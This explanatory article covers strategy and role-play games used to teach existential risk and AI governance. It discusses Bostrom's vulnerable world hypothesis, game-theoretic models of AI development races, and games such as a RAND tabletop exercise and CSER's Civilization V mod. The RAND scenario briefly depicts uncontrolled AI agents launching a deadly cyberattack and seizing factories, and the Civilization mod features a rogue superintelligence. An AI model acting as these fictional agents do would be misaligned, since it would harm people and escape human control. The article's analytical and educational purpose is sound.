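# Strategy games as tools for teaching existential risk and technology governance

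## What these games are and the choices they teach

Strategy games about existential risk and technology governance let players make decisions that normally belong to governments, armies and companies, and see what they might have to give up to keep a dangerous technology under control. In a strategy game, the outcome depends mainly on the players' decisions about goals, resources and rivals. Most games on this subject are also serious games, whose makers want to teach, train or inform people as well as entertain them. Officials played political games about nuclear crises during the Cold War, and since 2017 academics and policy institutes have built similar exercises around advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

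In an exercise from RAND, a US policy research organisation, ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this scenario with officials, former officials and analysts. Players in every run wanted to shut down the machines at risk, but they did not know which ones to choose, whether the government could do it, or how much harm the shutdown itself would cause. They could wait for better intelligence and risk another attack, or act early on a guess. Players thought an attack by China called for an assertive military response, but an AI system acting on its own called for rapid cooperation with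 China, and no government could do both. In two runs, the groups also worked backwards from the crisis and discussed protecting people by building shutdown switches into networked products. These switches would give someone the power to turn off machines that belong to others, and the idea raised worries about security and civil rights.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) dates the concept to the early 2000s. The concept includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. The twenty-six deaths in the RAND scenario are far below that threshold, but the scenario moves towards it in the second turn, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

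Technology governance means the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that steer how people develop and use a technology. Much of it reduces risk by restricting what people, companies or states may do, or by monitoring them more closely, which creates a freedom-safety trade-off. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a mild example in which a society lets only a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. Hobbyists and small laboratories would lose some independence, but everyone would be somewhat safer from home-made pathogens. Bostrom's main concern is a case that would require far more severe limits.

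### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black one more through luck than careful policy.

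We were lucky that a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough, closing every physics department would only have delayed the moment someone else worked it out. Confiscating glass and batteries would have required informants, police raids and savage punishments, and many cities would still have been destroyed.

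Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present order, in which states cannot watch and intercept individuals reliably enough to make even the most abhorred crimes virtually impossible, and the world has no dependable way of making states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely in this condition. Many people and governments follow their own interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets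 this threshold well below extinction because a disaster of that size would be bad enough to make drastic precautions worth considering, and he notes that one could state a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe.

Different black balls call for different controls. Where a single person can destroy a city, as in the story of the easy bomb, controls have to reach individuals. Where a new weapon rewards whichever state strikes first, the danger comes from governments, so closer surveillance of citizens does little good and might make matters worse. Bostrom sees a similar structure in a race to build superintelligent AI, if the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to somebody less careful. A much worse form of global warming would come from millions of slightly harmful acts, and the police would not need to prevent any of them in advance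 if states agreed on limits and enforced them. A technology could also cause a catastrophe by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the US bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but a hidden error in such a calculation could one day be fatal.

Bostrom considers milder remedies before he turns to policing. Halting all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is worth trying, but it fails where no adequate protection exists. Changing people's motives achieves surprisingly little. Suppose the number of would-be destroyers needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall within any of five powers of ten. Halving the number of such people lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which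 cuts the chance of catastrophe by about six percentage points. Bostrom roughly estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent in this type of risk.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would mean an institution able to compel states to give up a weapon or to supervise their own citizens, although for the purposes of this argument a single dominant superpower could do the same. Both would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so Bostrom argues that at least the capacity would have to exist beforehand.

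### The danger in the remedy

Powers strong enough to stop every would-be destroyer could also keep a tyranny in place permanently. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), argued that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for something worse. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Caplan admits that this is guesswork, and the figure does not separate out the share of the danger that comes from attempts to manage other risks. History still gives reason for the worry, since totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so the objection sets one existential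 risk against another, as well as liberty against survival.

Bostrom concedes a good deal of this. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and a surveillance system held in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to whoever took control of it. He answers that engineers could design the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone uses it, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in panic. He doesn't estimate how likely either possibility is. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and offers it only as one reason for stronger controls, which other reasons might outweigh. Tabarrok, who attacks the surveillance remedy in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, accepts that reading of Bostrom but still thinks the narrower claim is wrong.

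In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that tyranny may enlarge the group that Bostrom fears. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence that repression produces many such people. Ćirković also makes a more practical proposal, borrowed from gaming, that researchers should draw up a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which earlier ones unlock later ones, and look for the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

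Much of the disagreement is about how much warning dangerous technologies will give and how far institutions can be trusted with emergency powers. With years of warning, societies can wait and fit the controls to the threat. Building emergency powers early is less reckless than Caplan fears if institutions reliably keep them to their original purpose. Nobody can test these questions on the real world. Smith and colleagues defend games on similar grounds, as a way to explore a policy problem before anyone knows how its parts fit together. But a game can only work through the assumptions someone puts into it, so it matters a great deal who decides what happens when a player acts.

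### Who decides what happens

In a board game, the players work out the results themselves by applying printed rules with cards and dice, usually over one to four hours. The rules reflect the designer's view of the world, and the game scholar Ian Bogost calls persuasion through rules procedural rhetoric. In a computer strategy game, software works out the results, and play may last a few minutes or many evenings. *AI Governance Strategy Builder*, a small browser game, lets the player choose a worldview, a budget of resources and a package of institutions, laws and technical controls. The program then combines those choices with chance and with bonuses or penalties for how well the institutions fit together.

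Role-play depends much more on the person running it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) defines a role-play game as one in which people assume roles and act out a situation realistically to see where certain strategies might lead. In the project's early sessions, players could attempt anything they liked over four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. A facilitator ran the session, narrated events and decided what the players' actions achieved. The project became Intelligence Rising, a simulation of a race to build advanced AI. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, a standard session lasts about four hours, and the game now exists in five versions, including a board game.

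A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. RAND's version takes two hours and has two turns, both written in advance, with a facilitator to draw out discussion. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members responding to criminal misuse of an AI model that their own state had backed. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model that anyone could download, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. Players in such an exercise have little power to change the story, however well they argue.

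Megagames are the largest format and often fill most of a day. A College of Charleston library guide describes them as having from 50 to hundreds of players, divided into teams with secret goals and overseen by umpires known as "Control". But *Defining Megagames*, a designer's essay from Megagame Maker, holds that no single feature makes a game a megagame and that some have only a few players. The Endgame, a 2026 event in Berkeley about the future of AI, had around 40 players and three rounds, and one participant said it lasted an hour and a half.

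Adjudication, or deciding the result of a player's action, can rest on fixed rules, dice or judgement. Fixed rules treat every group alike but cannot cover a move that the designer never imagined. Judgement can cover such a move, but it brings in the umpire's own beliefs. Avin and colleagues found that results in their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's picture of the world. In a later version, they let dice settle whether AI research succeeded, with one die for each unit of talent that a team assigned to a project. A game designer who played The Endgame complains in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* that a team could simply declare that it had released a new model or launched a cyberattack, and that only the game master's discretion limited what it could do in a turn. Software has begun to help with the workload. In 2026, faculty at the US Army War College used a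 language model to flesh out their rulings on students' moves, as the college's journal War Room describes. Faster rulings still depend on the judgement of whoever makes them, so a player who leaves convinced that AI treaties always collapse may mainly have learned what the facilitator thinks.

The debrief, a discussion after play in which participants compare the game with the world, is the main chance to catch this. Avin and colleagues use it to reveal what the facilitator kept hidden and to record where players disagree with how actions turned out. They also warn players at this point that the game assumes fairly rapid technological progress, an assumption that experts dispute.

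### What a game might change

A game might change what players know, how likely or serious they think a danger is, which policies they support, or what they do afterwards. A change in one need not bring a change in the others. Someone who has played the Los Angeles scenario may be able to explain why cyberattacks are hard to trace, but think a real one no more likely than before. Another player may leave badly frightened and still oppose compulsory shutdown switches, just as a reader can accept Bostrom's hypothesis and reject his Panopticon. A third may come to support the switches but never mention them to a colleague or a member of parliament.

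The evidence is uneven across the four outcomes of knowledge, perceived risk, policy preferences and later behaviour. Questionnaires before and after play can detect changes in knowledge, and experiments on games about climate change and other public problems also compare players with people who did not play. Evidence on perceived risk includes surveys and personal accounts such as *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by someone who played a rogue AI in a group of a dozen people. Players who were unaffected by a session have less reason to write such accounts. Organisers' records show which policies people chose during play, but someone acting as president may order things they would never vote for. Later behaviour is the hardest to study, because researchers have to find the players again months later and estimate what they would have done without the game.

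## How rules turn a policy trade-off into something players can see

Players learn much of what a strategy game teaches from what its rules allow, reward and punish, without anyone stating it. In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) describes his five-year-old son playing Animal Crossing, a video game about village life. The boy wanted to buy furniture, but also to pay off his mortgage so that he could have a bigger house. Once he had paid, the village shopkeeper offered him an extension and another loan, and he had more rooms to furnish. The shopkeeper's store also grew with each large repayment. The boy began to understand the cycle of debt and possessions because he was going through it himself.

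Bogost calls this procedural rhetoric. He treats a set of rules as a model, and a model as a claim about how something works, which players examine by trying out the moves open to them. His sharpest political example is The McDonald's Videogame, by the Italian art collective Molleindustria, in which the player runs the pastures, the slaughterhouse, the restaurants and the head office. Land is scarce, so a player who wants to expand has to bribe a governor or bulldoze rainforest. When campaigners complain, the player can quieten them by lobbying. Molleindustria wrote the rules so that nobody can keep the company going for long without acting unethically. The US Army used the same technique to recruit. In its free game America's Army, a player who shoots the drill sergeant is put in a cell, and completing missions raises an "Honor" score without any mention of the politics behind them. Bogost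 accepts that all games reflect their makers' biases, and he wants players to learn to read and dispute them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, focuses more on what players want than on what they conclude. A designer sets the player's goals and abilities, and the player temporarily adopts the goals as if they mattered in themselves. Nguyen tries hard to beat his wife at racquetball, but he could sensibly refuse free lessons that would make their matches one-sided, because he values the struggle. In the same way, a policy adviser who plays the head of an AI company may spend two hours badly wanting to win the race without wishing any real company to win it. The adviser catches herself looking for reasons to skip a safety test, whereas a briefing paper could only explain why a company might skip one.

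*Simulating Interdisciplinary Ethics in the Engineering Business through an AI Startup Game* (Goetze, 2026) applies Nguyen's idea to teaching at Cornell University. Participants play the staff of a fictional AI company, and the case changes with their decisions and with chance, unlike the fixed case studies common in engineering ethics. Goetze has not yet studied whether the method works. *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, a reply to Nguyen, questions whether people have the stable selves that Nguyen's account relies on, and concludes that games look more like life, and riskier, than we might hope. If so, players could keep the competitive habit after the game, along with the insight.

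In *Against Procedurality*, Sicart objects that theories like Bogost's reduce players to completing a message the designer has already written. Players bring their own values, bend the rules and often play mainly for each other's company, so in his view a game's meaning arises in play and not in the rules alone. He points out that designers who trust rules to carry meaning still publish explanations. Rod Humble, for instance, had to explain on a website what the rules of his abstract game The Marriage stood for. Sicart also complains that the theory is argued without empirical data. First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* disputes the charge that Bogost ignores the player, and Bogost does expect players to judge the model for themselves.

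Sicart's objection applies more strongly to governance games than to the solitary puzzles he criticises, because a group is harder to predict than one person at a screen. One group may discover deterrence while another spends the session on a feud between two friends. A reviewer of Bogost's book makes a similar complaint in *Concluding Remarks*, recalling many people who just wanted to play and noting that games sometimes teach things nobody intended. Studying the rules can show what a designer made easy to learn, but finding out what players learned requires asking them.

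### When role-play suits a problem

Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, recommends simulation games and related exercises for high-stakes problems that are both complex and obscure. He calls a problem complex when its outcome depends on many separate actors responding to one another and on large organisations coordinating. He calls it obscure when people don't know, or don't agree on, who the relevant actors are, what they could do, what would follow and which values are at stake. Computer models are poorly suited to such problems because the modeller must settle these questions before starting. Expert panels are also poorly suited because speculating openly about how a particular government will behave is likely to offend someone present.

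Role-players have to respond to each other, which can reveal consequences nobody had thought of. In 1990 a British exercise simulated the creation of internal markets in the National Health Service. The players who bought care ran short of money and pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. This showed a need to negotiate measures of quality in advance.

In *Role Playing*, J. Scott Armstrong (2001) concluded that role-play works best as a forecasting method when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. Across five real situations, 56 per cent of 143 predictions based on role-players' decisions were correct, compared with 16 per cent of 172 predictions by experts using unaided judgement. He warned that researchers who test methods on past events may pick surprising ones, which makes the experts look worse. The figures also measure only how well role-play predicts decisions,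 so they don't show whether a game teaches well.

Avin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Parson in support of role-play about AI. They adopt Armstrong's conditions of large changes and conflict but omit his condition that there be few parties. He found that role-play with many parties had no advantage over simpler methods. For example, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict presidential nominees. Once opinion polls existed, the conventions and the polls each got eight out of twelve right. Parson, however, values games partly because many organisations must work together. A game with two governments and two companies therefore fits Armstrong's method better than it reflects the real politics of AI. That is acceptable in a classroom, as long as nobody presents the ending as a forecast.

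### A race small enough to solve

The following game illustrates the trade-off but does not model any real industry. Each of n companies secretly picks a level of risk, x, between 0 and 1. More risk means faster progress, so a company's share of a prize worth 1 is its x divided by the sum of everyone's x. If all of them pick 0, they share the prize equally. The probability that the world survives is the product of all the (1 − x) terms. If it does not survive, every company gets nothing.

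Suppose two companies promise each other to take no risk. The world is certain to survive, and each company has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one breaks the promise and accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it takes the whole prize if the world survives, so its expected payoff rises to 0.99. Its rival has the same incentive, so the promise is worth little without enforcement.

To see where they end up, write S for the sum of all the risks. Company i expects

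(xᵢ / S) × (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ).

If it takes slightly more risk, its share grows at a proportional rate of 1/xᵢ − 1/S, while the chance of survival shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − xᵢ). The company stops where the two rates are equal. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone, so here the rates must balance for every company at once, which happens only if they all pick the same x. Then S = nx, and

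(n − 1)/(nx) = 1/(1 − x), so x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

With two companies, x is 1/3. The world survives with probability (2/3)², or 44 per cent, and each company's expected payoff is 0.22, less than half of what mutual restraint would bring. Neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. If one moves to 0.2 or 0.5 while the other stays at 1/3, its expected payoff falls to 0.20. With three companies, x rises to 2/5 and the chance of survival falls to 22 per cent. The only other equilibria are degenerate ones in which at least two companies pick 1, so the world is certain to end whatever anyone else does.

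If inspectors hold every company to a risk of at most 0.1, both companies take exactly that risk, and the chance of survival rises to 81 per cent. But the inspectors' visits, delays and demands for information reduce each company's payoff by a fraction k, so each expects 0.405 × (1 − k). This is more than the 0.22 each expects without inspectors only if k is below about 0.45.

| Companies | Risk each takes | World survives | Each expects | Each expects if nobody takes risks | World survives with inspections | Inspections pay while k is below |
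|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 81% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 22% | 0.07 | 0.33 | 73% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 59% | 0.91 |

The designer has to choose k, which sets how heavily the game penalizes lost freedom. If k is 0.3, each of two inspected companies expects 0.28, and the players will probably conclude that inspection is wise. If k is 0.6, each expects 0.16, and the players have good reason to vote inspection down, although the technology is as dangerous as before. Players cannot discover the right value of k by playing, just as players of Molleindustria's game cannot discover how corrupt the fast-food business is.

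Two less obvious choices also affect the result. If k stays the same however strict the inspectors are, a total ban on risk beats a limit of 0.1, because the added strictness carries no extra penalty. The rules also give scores only to companies. A member of the public who cared only about survival would accept inspections at any k, while one who feared that inspectors would abuse their powers might reject them even if k were zero.

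### A race in which skill matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, presents a better-known model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

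In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

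In the worked game above, every company's shortcuts threaten the world, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model a losing team's carelessness harms nobody. The worked game also has nothing like μ, so no amount of skill can make shortcuts pointless, and because a company gains nothing from a rival's share, its enmity is effectively fixed at 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and steering research towards approaches in which shortcuts bring little advantage. In both models, rivalry can make careful people careless, but a policymaker would look for different remedies depending on which model they used.

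In the Oxford model, knowing more about capabilities can also make disaster more likely. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any capability, and 67 per cent if each team knows only its own or if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and when capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. The paper acknowledges that secrecy may also prevent the trust needed for an agreement. A game built on this model will lead players to think that ignorance protects them, while one built around verifying a treaty will lead them to think the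 opposite.

### What designers can adjust

Designers usually present a trade-off through devices more familiar than an equation. Each choice of device builds in an answer to a question that informed people disagree about, and often no one notices.

A shared loss condition is a rule under which one event, such as human extinction, makes every player lose. It lets rivals see that they have a common interest. But the designer also decides how much worse extinction is than ordinary defeat, and in the worked game both are worth zero. If each of the two companies earned one extra point if the world survived, the equilibrium risk would fall from 1/3 to 1/7 and the chance of survival would rise from 44 to 73 per cent, even with no inspectors. A designer who leaves out that point is assuming that executives value survival only because it lets them collect the prize.

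Private victory conditions give each player a separate, often secret, goal. They help explain why people who agree about a danger still fail to act on it together. They can also decide the outcome in advance. If the Chinese president's card reads "lead the world in AI" and a treaty collapses, the collapse is better evidence of the card's effect than of how China would behave. When players read the card can also matter. Armstrong reports an experiment with a legal dispute in which pairs who read their roles before the facts of the case reached different outcomes from pairs who read the facts first.

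Scarce actions make players choose between safety and progress, since a turn used for testing can't be used for research. Avin and colleagues limited the supply of talent in their AI game to create tension and push players towards more creative solutions. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so this scarcity may lead players to think wrongly that safety always competes with progress. Molleindustria's argument about corruption also depends on scarcity, because players with plenty of land would not need to bribe the governor.

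The same AI game lets organisations do research in secret. Players then grow suspicious of each other even if nobody is hiding anything, and they learn how a race begins, with each side cutting safety because it fears that another will finish first. In the worked game, the companies choose in secret and play only one round, so they cannot build reputations. If they could see each other's past choices and expected to keep playing, each might keep its risk at zero because the other could threaten to return to 1/3. Players who have seen only the one-round version may become too pessimistic about cooperation.

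A risk meter shows danger building up from many small actions. Avin and colleagues use a measure of "world chaos", which combines various side effects of AI, including the chance that hype distracts governments from inequality and climate change. Putting such different harms on one scale implies that a small reduction in one makes up for a small increase in another. A visible meter also lets players see how much more risk they can take before a catastrophe, and a sensible competitor will take all of it. If the facilitator hides the meter, the uncertainty is more realistic, but players may see the catastrophe as an arbitrary punishment.

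When harm is delayed, the benefits arrive now and the damage arrives several turns later, when somebody else may be in charge. In The McDonald's Videogame, overworked fields eventually turn to dead earth. The delay is hard to convey in an afternoon, because a player whose decisions cause damage in 2060 will still be playing when the game reaches that year twenty minutes later. Parson found that the long gaps between turns in environmental exercises tend to feel arbitrary. Players and designers are also tempted to invent a miraculous technology or a religious awakening that makes the problem go away.

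When a game uses dice, players see that a good decision can end badly. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Climate Centre describes a game in which teams put money into either production or protection and then roll a die. A roll of 1 to 5 means mild weather, which rewards production, and a 6 means an extreme event, which rewards protection. Over five rounds a team has a 40 per cent chance of never rolling a 6, in which case a team that spent nothing on protection appears to have chosen well. Luck can also hide the benefit of inspections in the worked game. If one group plays two companies with inspections and another plays without them, there is just a 45 per cent chance that only the inspected world survives. Dice also give the danger a known probability, which nobody has for an AI catastrophe.

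A separate score for liberty lets players see the loss of freedom, which k hides in a company's profits. But if the designer adds that score to the others to find a winner, the total again sets an exchange rate between freedom and safety. The designer can avoid this by reporting the two scores side by side and letting the group argue over which result it prefers. A single liberty score still doesn't show who has lost freedom or whether they can get it back. The designer could instead treat permanent tyranny as a second shared loss. If inspections in the two-company game led to it with probability t, and had no other downside, they would be worthwhile as long as t stayed below the same threshold of 0.45.

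### Does the game assume its conclusion?

A sceptic can object that such a game assumes what it is meant to show. If the designer writes rules under which reckless companies may end the world, then players who destroy it have learned nothing about whether recklessness is dangerous in reality.

This complaint is correct about evidence, because no result of the worked game should make anyone think an AI disaster more likely. Players can learn that if shortcuts are dangerous, rivals who know it may take them anyway, without being stupid or wicked. The worry is that players will forget that this lesson is conditional. Parson warns that the vividness of these exercises makes people too confident in the lessons they draw, although each session is a tiny sample of a complicated event. He also cites a report that Japanese officers rigged naval war games before the battle of Midway, and that the results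 misled senior commanders into approving the attack.

One reply is to let players change the assumption. Suppose x now measures how many of the available shortcuts a company takes, and d is the probability that one company taking all of them would end the world. Each (1 − x) in the survival formula becomes (1 − dx). When d is 1, this is the original game. When d is 0.5, two companies take 2/3 of the shortcuts instead of 1/3, and the probability of survival is still 44 per cent because the extra shortcuts cancel the improvement in safety. Survival improves only when d falls below 1/3. When d is 0.1, the companies take every shortcut, the probability of survival is 81 per cent, and inspections with the same limit on x are worthwhile only while k is below about 0.17. When d is 0, inspections are a waste. A sceptic and a believer can each choose a value of d and see how much their disagreement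 matters to policy, which a fixed rule doesn't allow.

Adjusting a game's numbers leaves its structure in place, so a group could also try rival rule sets. It could play the race in which every company's shortcuts count, and then the Oxford version, in which only the winner's do. For forecasting, Armstrong similarly suggests about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions of the situation, and more if the results vary widely. Few organisers can gather the same officials ten times, but even a second version might stop players from treating the first as the truth. It would help if someone who disagreed with the original designer wrote it.

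The debrief is the remedy that takes the least effort and is most easily neglected. In a chapter quoted in a blog post, *Parson* (2007), Parson observes that anyone who uses a game to instruct decision-makers presumes that its structure is true and important, and that it is not outweighed by practical factors the players understand better. He therefore wants players to have equal standing with the designers to criticise the game. That is realistic for a civil servant who knows how a ministry behaves in a crisis, but a student new to AI policy has much less knowledge on which to base objections and will probably need a facilitator to point out the weak assumptions unprompted.

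## What published games say about freedom and safety through their rules

Anyone can read the rules of a published game and dispute them. The rules show what the designers assumed about who holds power, what counts as winning and whether a careful player can avoid disaster. But we can't infer what players learn from the rules alone, because people skip text, play on an easy setting or pursue goals of their own.

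### An AI race in Civilization V

In the computer game Civilization V, the player leads a people from ancient times to the near future, usually against computer-run rivals. In 2018 CSER released a mod for it, an add-on that changes the game's rules. The developer Shai Shapira built the mod, and Shahar Avin, who later worked on the role-play project that became Intelligence Rising, managed the work. Avin wanted players to experience the difficult decisions on the way to superintelligent AI, and he called games an excellent way to bring a complex message to a wide audience. He also hoped to interest people with the right skills in AI safety, as he explained in The Verge's *An institute studying 'existential risk' has made a Civilization mod*. MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* reports that the team also wanted to test its ideas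 in a simplified world and see how players responded.

In the ordinary game, the first civilisation to launch a spaceship to Alpha Centauri wins a scientific victory. In the mod, that victory goes to the first to collect enough AI research points. Certain buildings produce the points, but every research centre in the world also raises a shared counter of AI risk. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses. Players can slow the counter by building safety centres or by paying the small neutral city-states to build them. They can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilisations, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's summary of a talk by Avin.

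The time left depends on how many points the world adds each turn. Suppose, using invented values, that each research centre adds one point a turn and the world's civilisations together open one new centre every turn. The counter reaches 210 after twenty turns and passes the limit of 800 on the fortieth. It is only about a quarter full when half the time has gone, so a player who judges the danger by the counter will react late. If every civilisation stopped building research centres at turn 20, the counter would take another thirty turns to reach 800, ten more than without the freeze. If safety centres halved the rate from turn 20 without a freeze, it would take thirty-three turns. Doing both would give fifty-nine. With these values, neither measure adds much time alone, and the freeze requires the agreement of rivals who are also trying to win.

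A reviewer who played the mod felt little of this pressure. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, he describes playing at a difficulty level he usually found too easy. By the time the AI technologies appeared, he was so far ahead of his neighbours that he could wait for safety centres to become available. Military AI would have strengthened his army but greatly increased the risk, and he had no use for a stronger army. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way when the runner-up is far behind. The mod's rules create a race only when a player has a close rival, and many players never will. Avin had a harder time when he played. He told The Verge that a player caught between two aggressive civilisations spends so much on war that managing AI risk becomes very difficult.

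The reviewer did think two of the rules were realistic: players learn how to do AI research long before they learn how to make it safe, and the first to finish takes everything. His main complaint was that the number 800 tells players exactly when a system will become uncontrollable, when much of the real danger comes from not knowing. He also found the mod's arguments about AI only after finishing his game, because they were in the Civilopedia, the game's built-in encyclopedia, and nothing had prompted him to look there.

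Michael Cook, a researcher who built the game-designing program Angelina, criticised the same rule from the other side in a blog post called "Scientific Victory", part of which is reproduced in a MetaFilter discussion, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018). Cook objected that the rogue AI always arrives unless players prevent it, when it should only be a possibility. He took the message to be that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experiment with it leads to the end of civilisation. He thought this would matter little in a hobbyist's mod, but that Cambridge's name made it look like an academic finding. He also disliked the remedy, in which humanity makes technology its "slave" by building safety labs. He assumed that CSER had modelled these labs on itself, and Rock Paper Shotgun quotes his remark that the mod felt like "a branding activity for the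 lab".

Cook overstates what the rules imply about experiments, since the reviewer did AI research in the game and came to no harm. But he is right that the mod builds a disputed forecast into its rules. In MIT Technology Review, Avin answered the charge of spreading fear by saying that players see both the risk and the tools for reducing it. That addresses despair, but it doesn't help a player who doubts that the risk is real, because the mod has no setting in which the risk is absent.

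A different rule could have met both criticisms by giving each point on the counter a 1-in-800 chance of ending the game. A player would have a 22 per cent chance of losing before the counter passed 200, and a 37 per cent chance of surviving all 800 points. Disaster would be possible at any reading but never certain. But a player could lose everything to one unlucky draw after several evenings of play, and the reviewer admits that a sudden ending at an unknowable point doesn't sound much fun.

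The suspicion about branding is harder to settle. *Reassessing Persuasive Games* (2018), a blog post by a maker of serious games, argues that such games always did more to generate good publicity for the charities and non-profits that funded them than to persuade anyone. In the mod, players survive by funding more of the kind of research that CSER wants people to take up. CSER may well have wanted safety research because it believed in the danger, so the overlap doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a reason to ask what other remedies the designers could have included. Companies do most of the world's advanced AI research, but they do not exist in Civilization V, so a player can't regulate them or make them liable for harm. The scientists in the labs can't refuse an order or warn the public.

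### Losing a nuclear crisis

Chris Crawford's Balance of Power (1985) makes catastrophe a shared loss without using a counter to track it. The player is the US president or the Soviet general secretary and has eight years to gain more prestige than the other superpower. The player can, for example, send money, weapons and troops to friendly governments or support rebels against unfriendly ones. If the rival objects to a move, the player must either back down and lose prestige or insist and see whether the rival gives way. Each further step puts more prestige at stake and brings nuclear war closer, and at high levels of alert a war can begin by accident.

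In Chris Crawford's *Balance of Power*, a nuclear war ends the game for both sides. The screen shows a message that ends, "We do not reward failure," with no picture of an explosion. No amount of prestige earned before the war can make up for it. But surviving players are ranked only by prestige, so a player who wants to win has to run some risk. Someone who accepted a 10 per cent chance of war each year would reach the end of the game's eight years only 43 per cent of the time.

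In the mod, danger builds up with the number of laboratories, while in Balance of Power it comes from misjudging how much the other government cares about a particular country. Players reduce that danger by giving way over things that matter more to the rival than to them, and no safety building helps. They can therefore see both what they lose and what they gain through restraint. The score doesn't count the freedom of people in the smaller countries, even when a player topples their government to gain prestige or abandons them to end a crisis.

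### Cooperation against a shared threat

In Pandemic Legacy and Daybreak, all the players win or lose together, so nobody gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. The group must still decide which powers to use against the threat, and the rules of Pandemic Legacy are unusually pointed about that choice.

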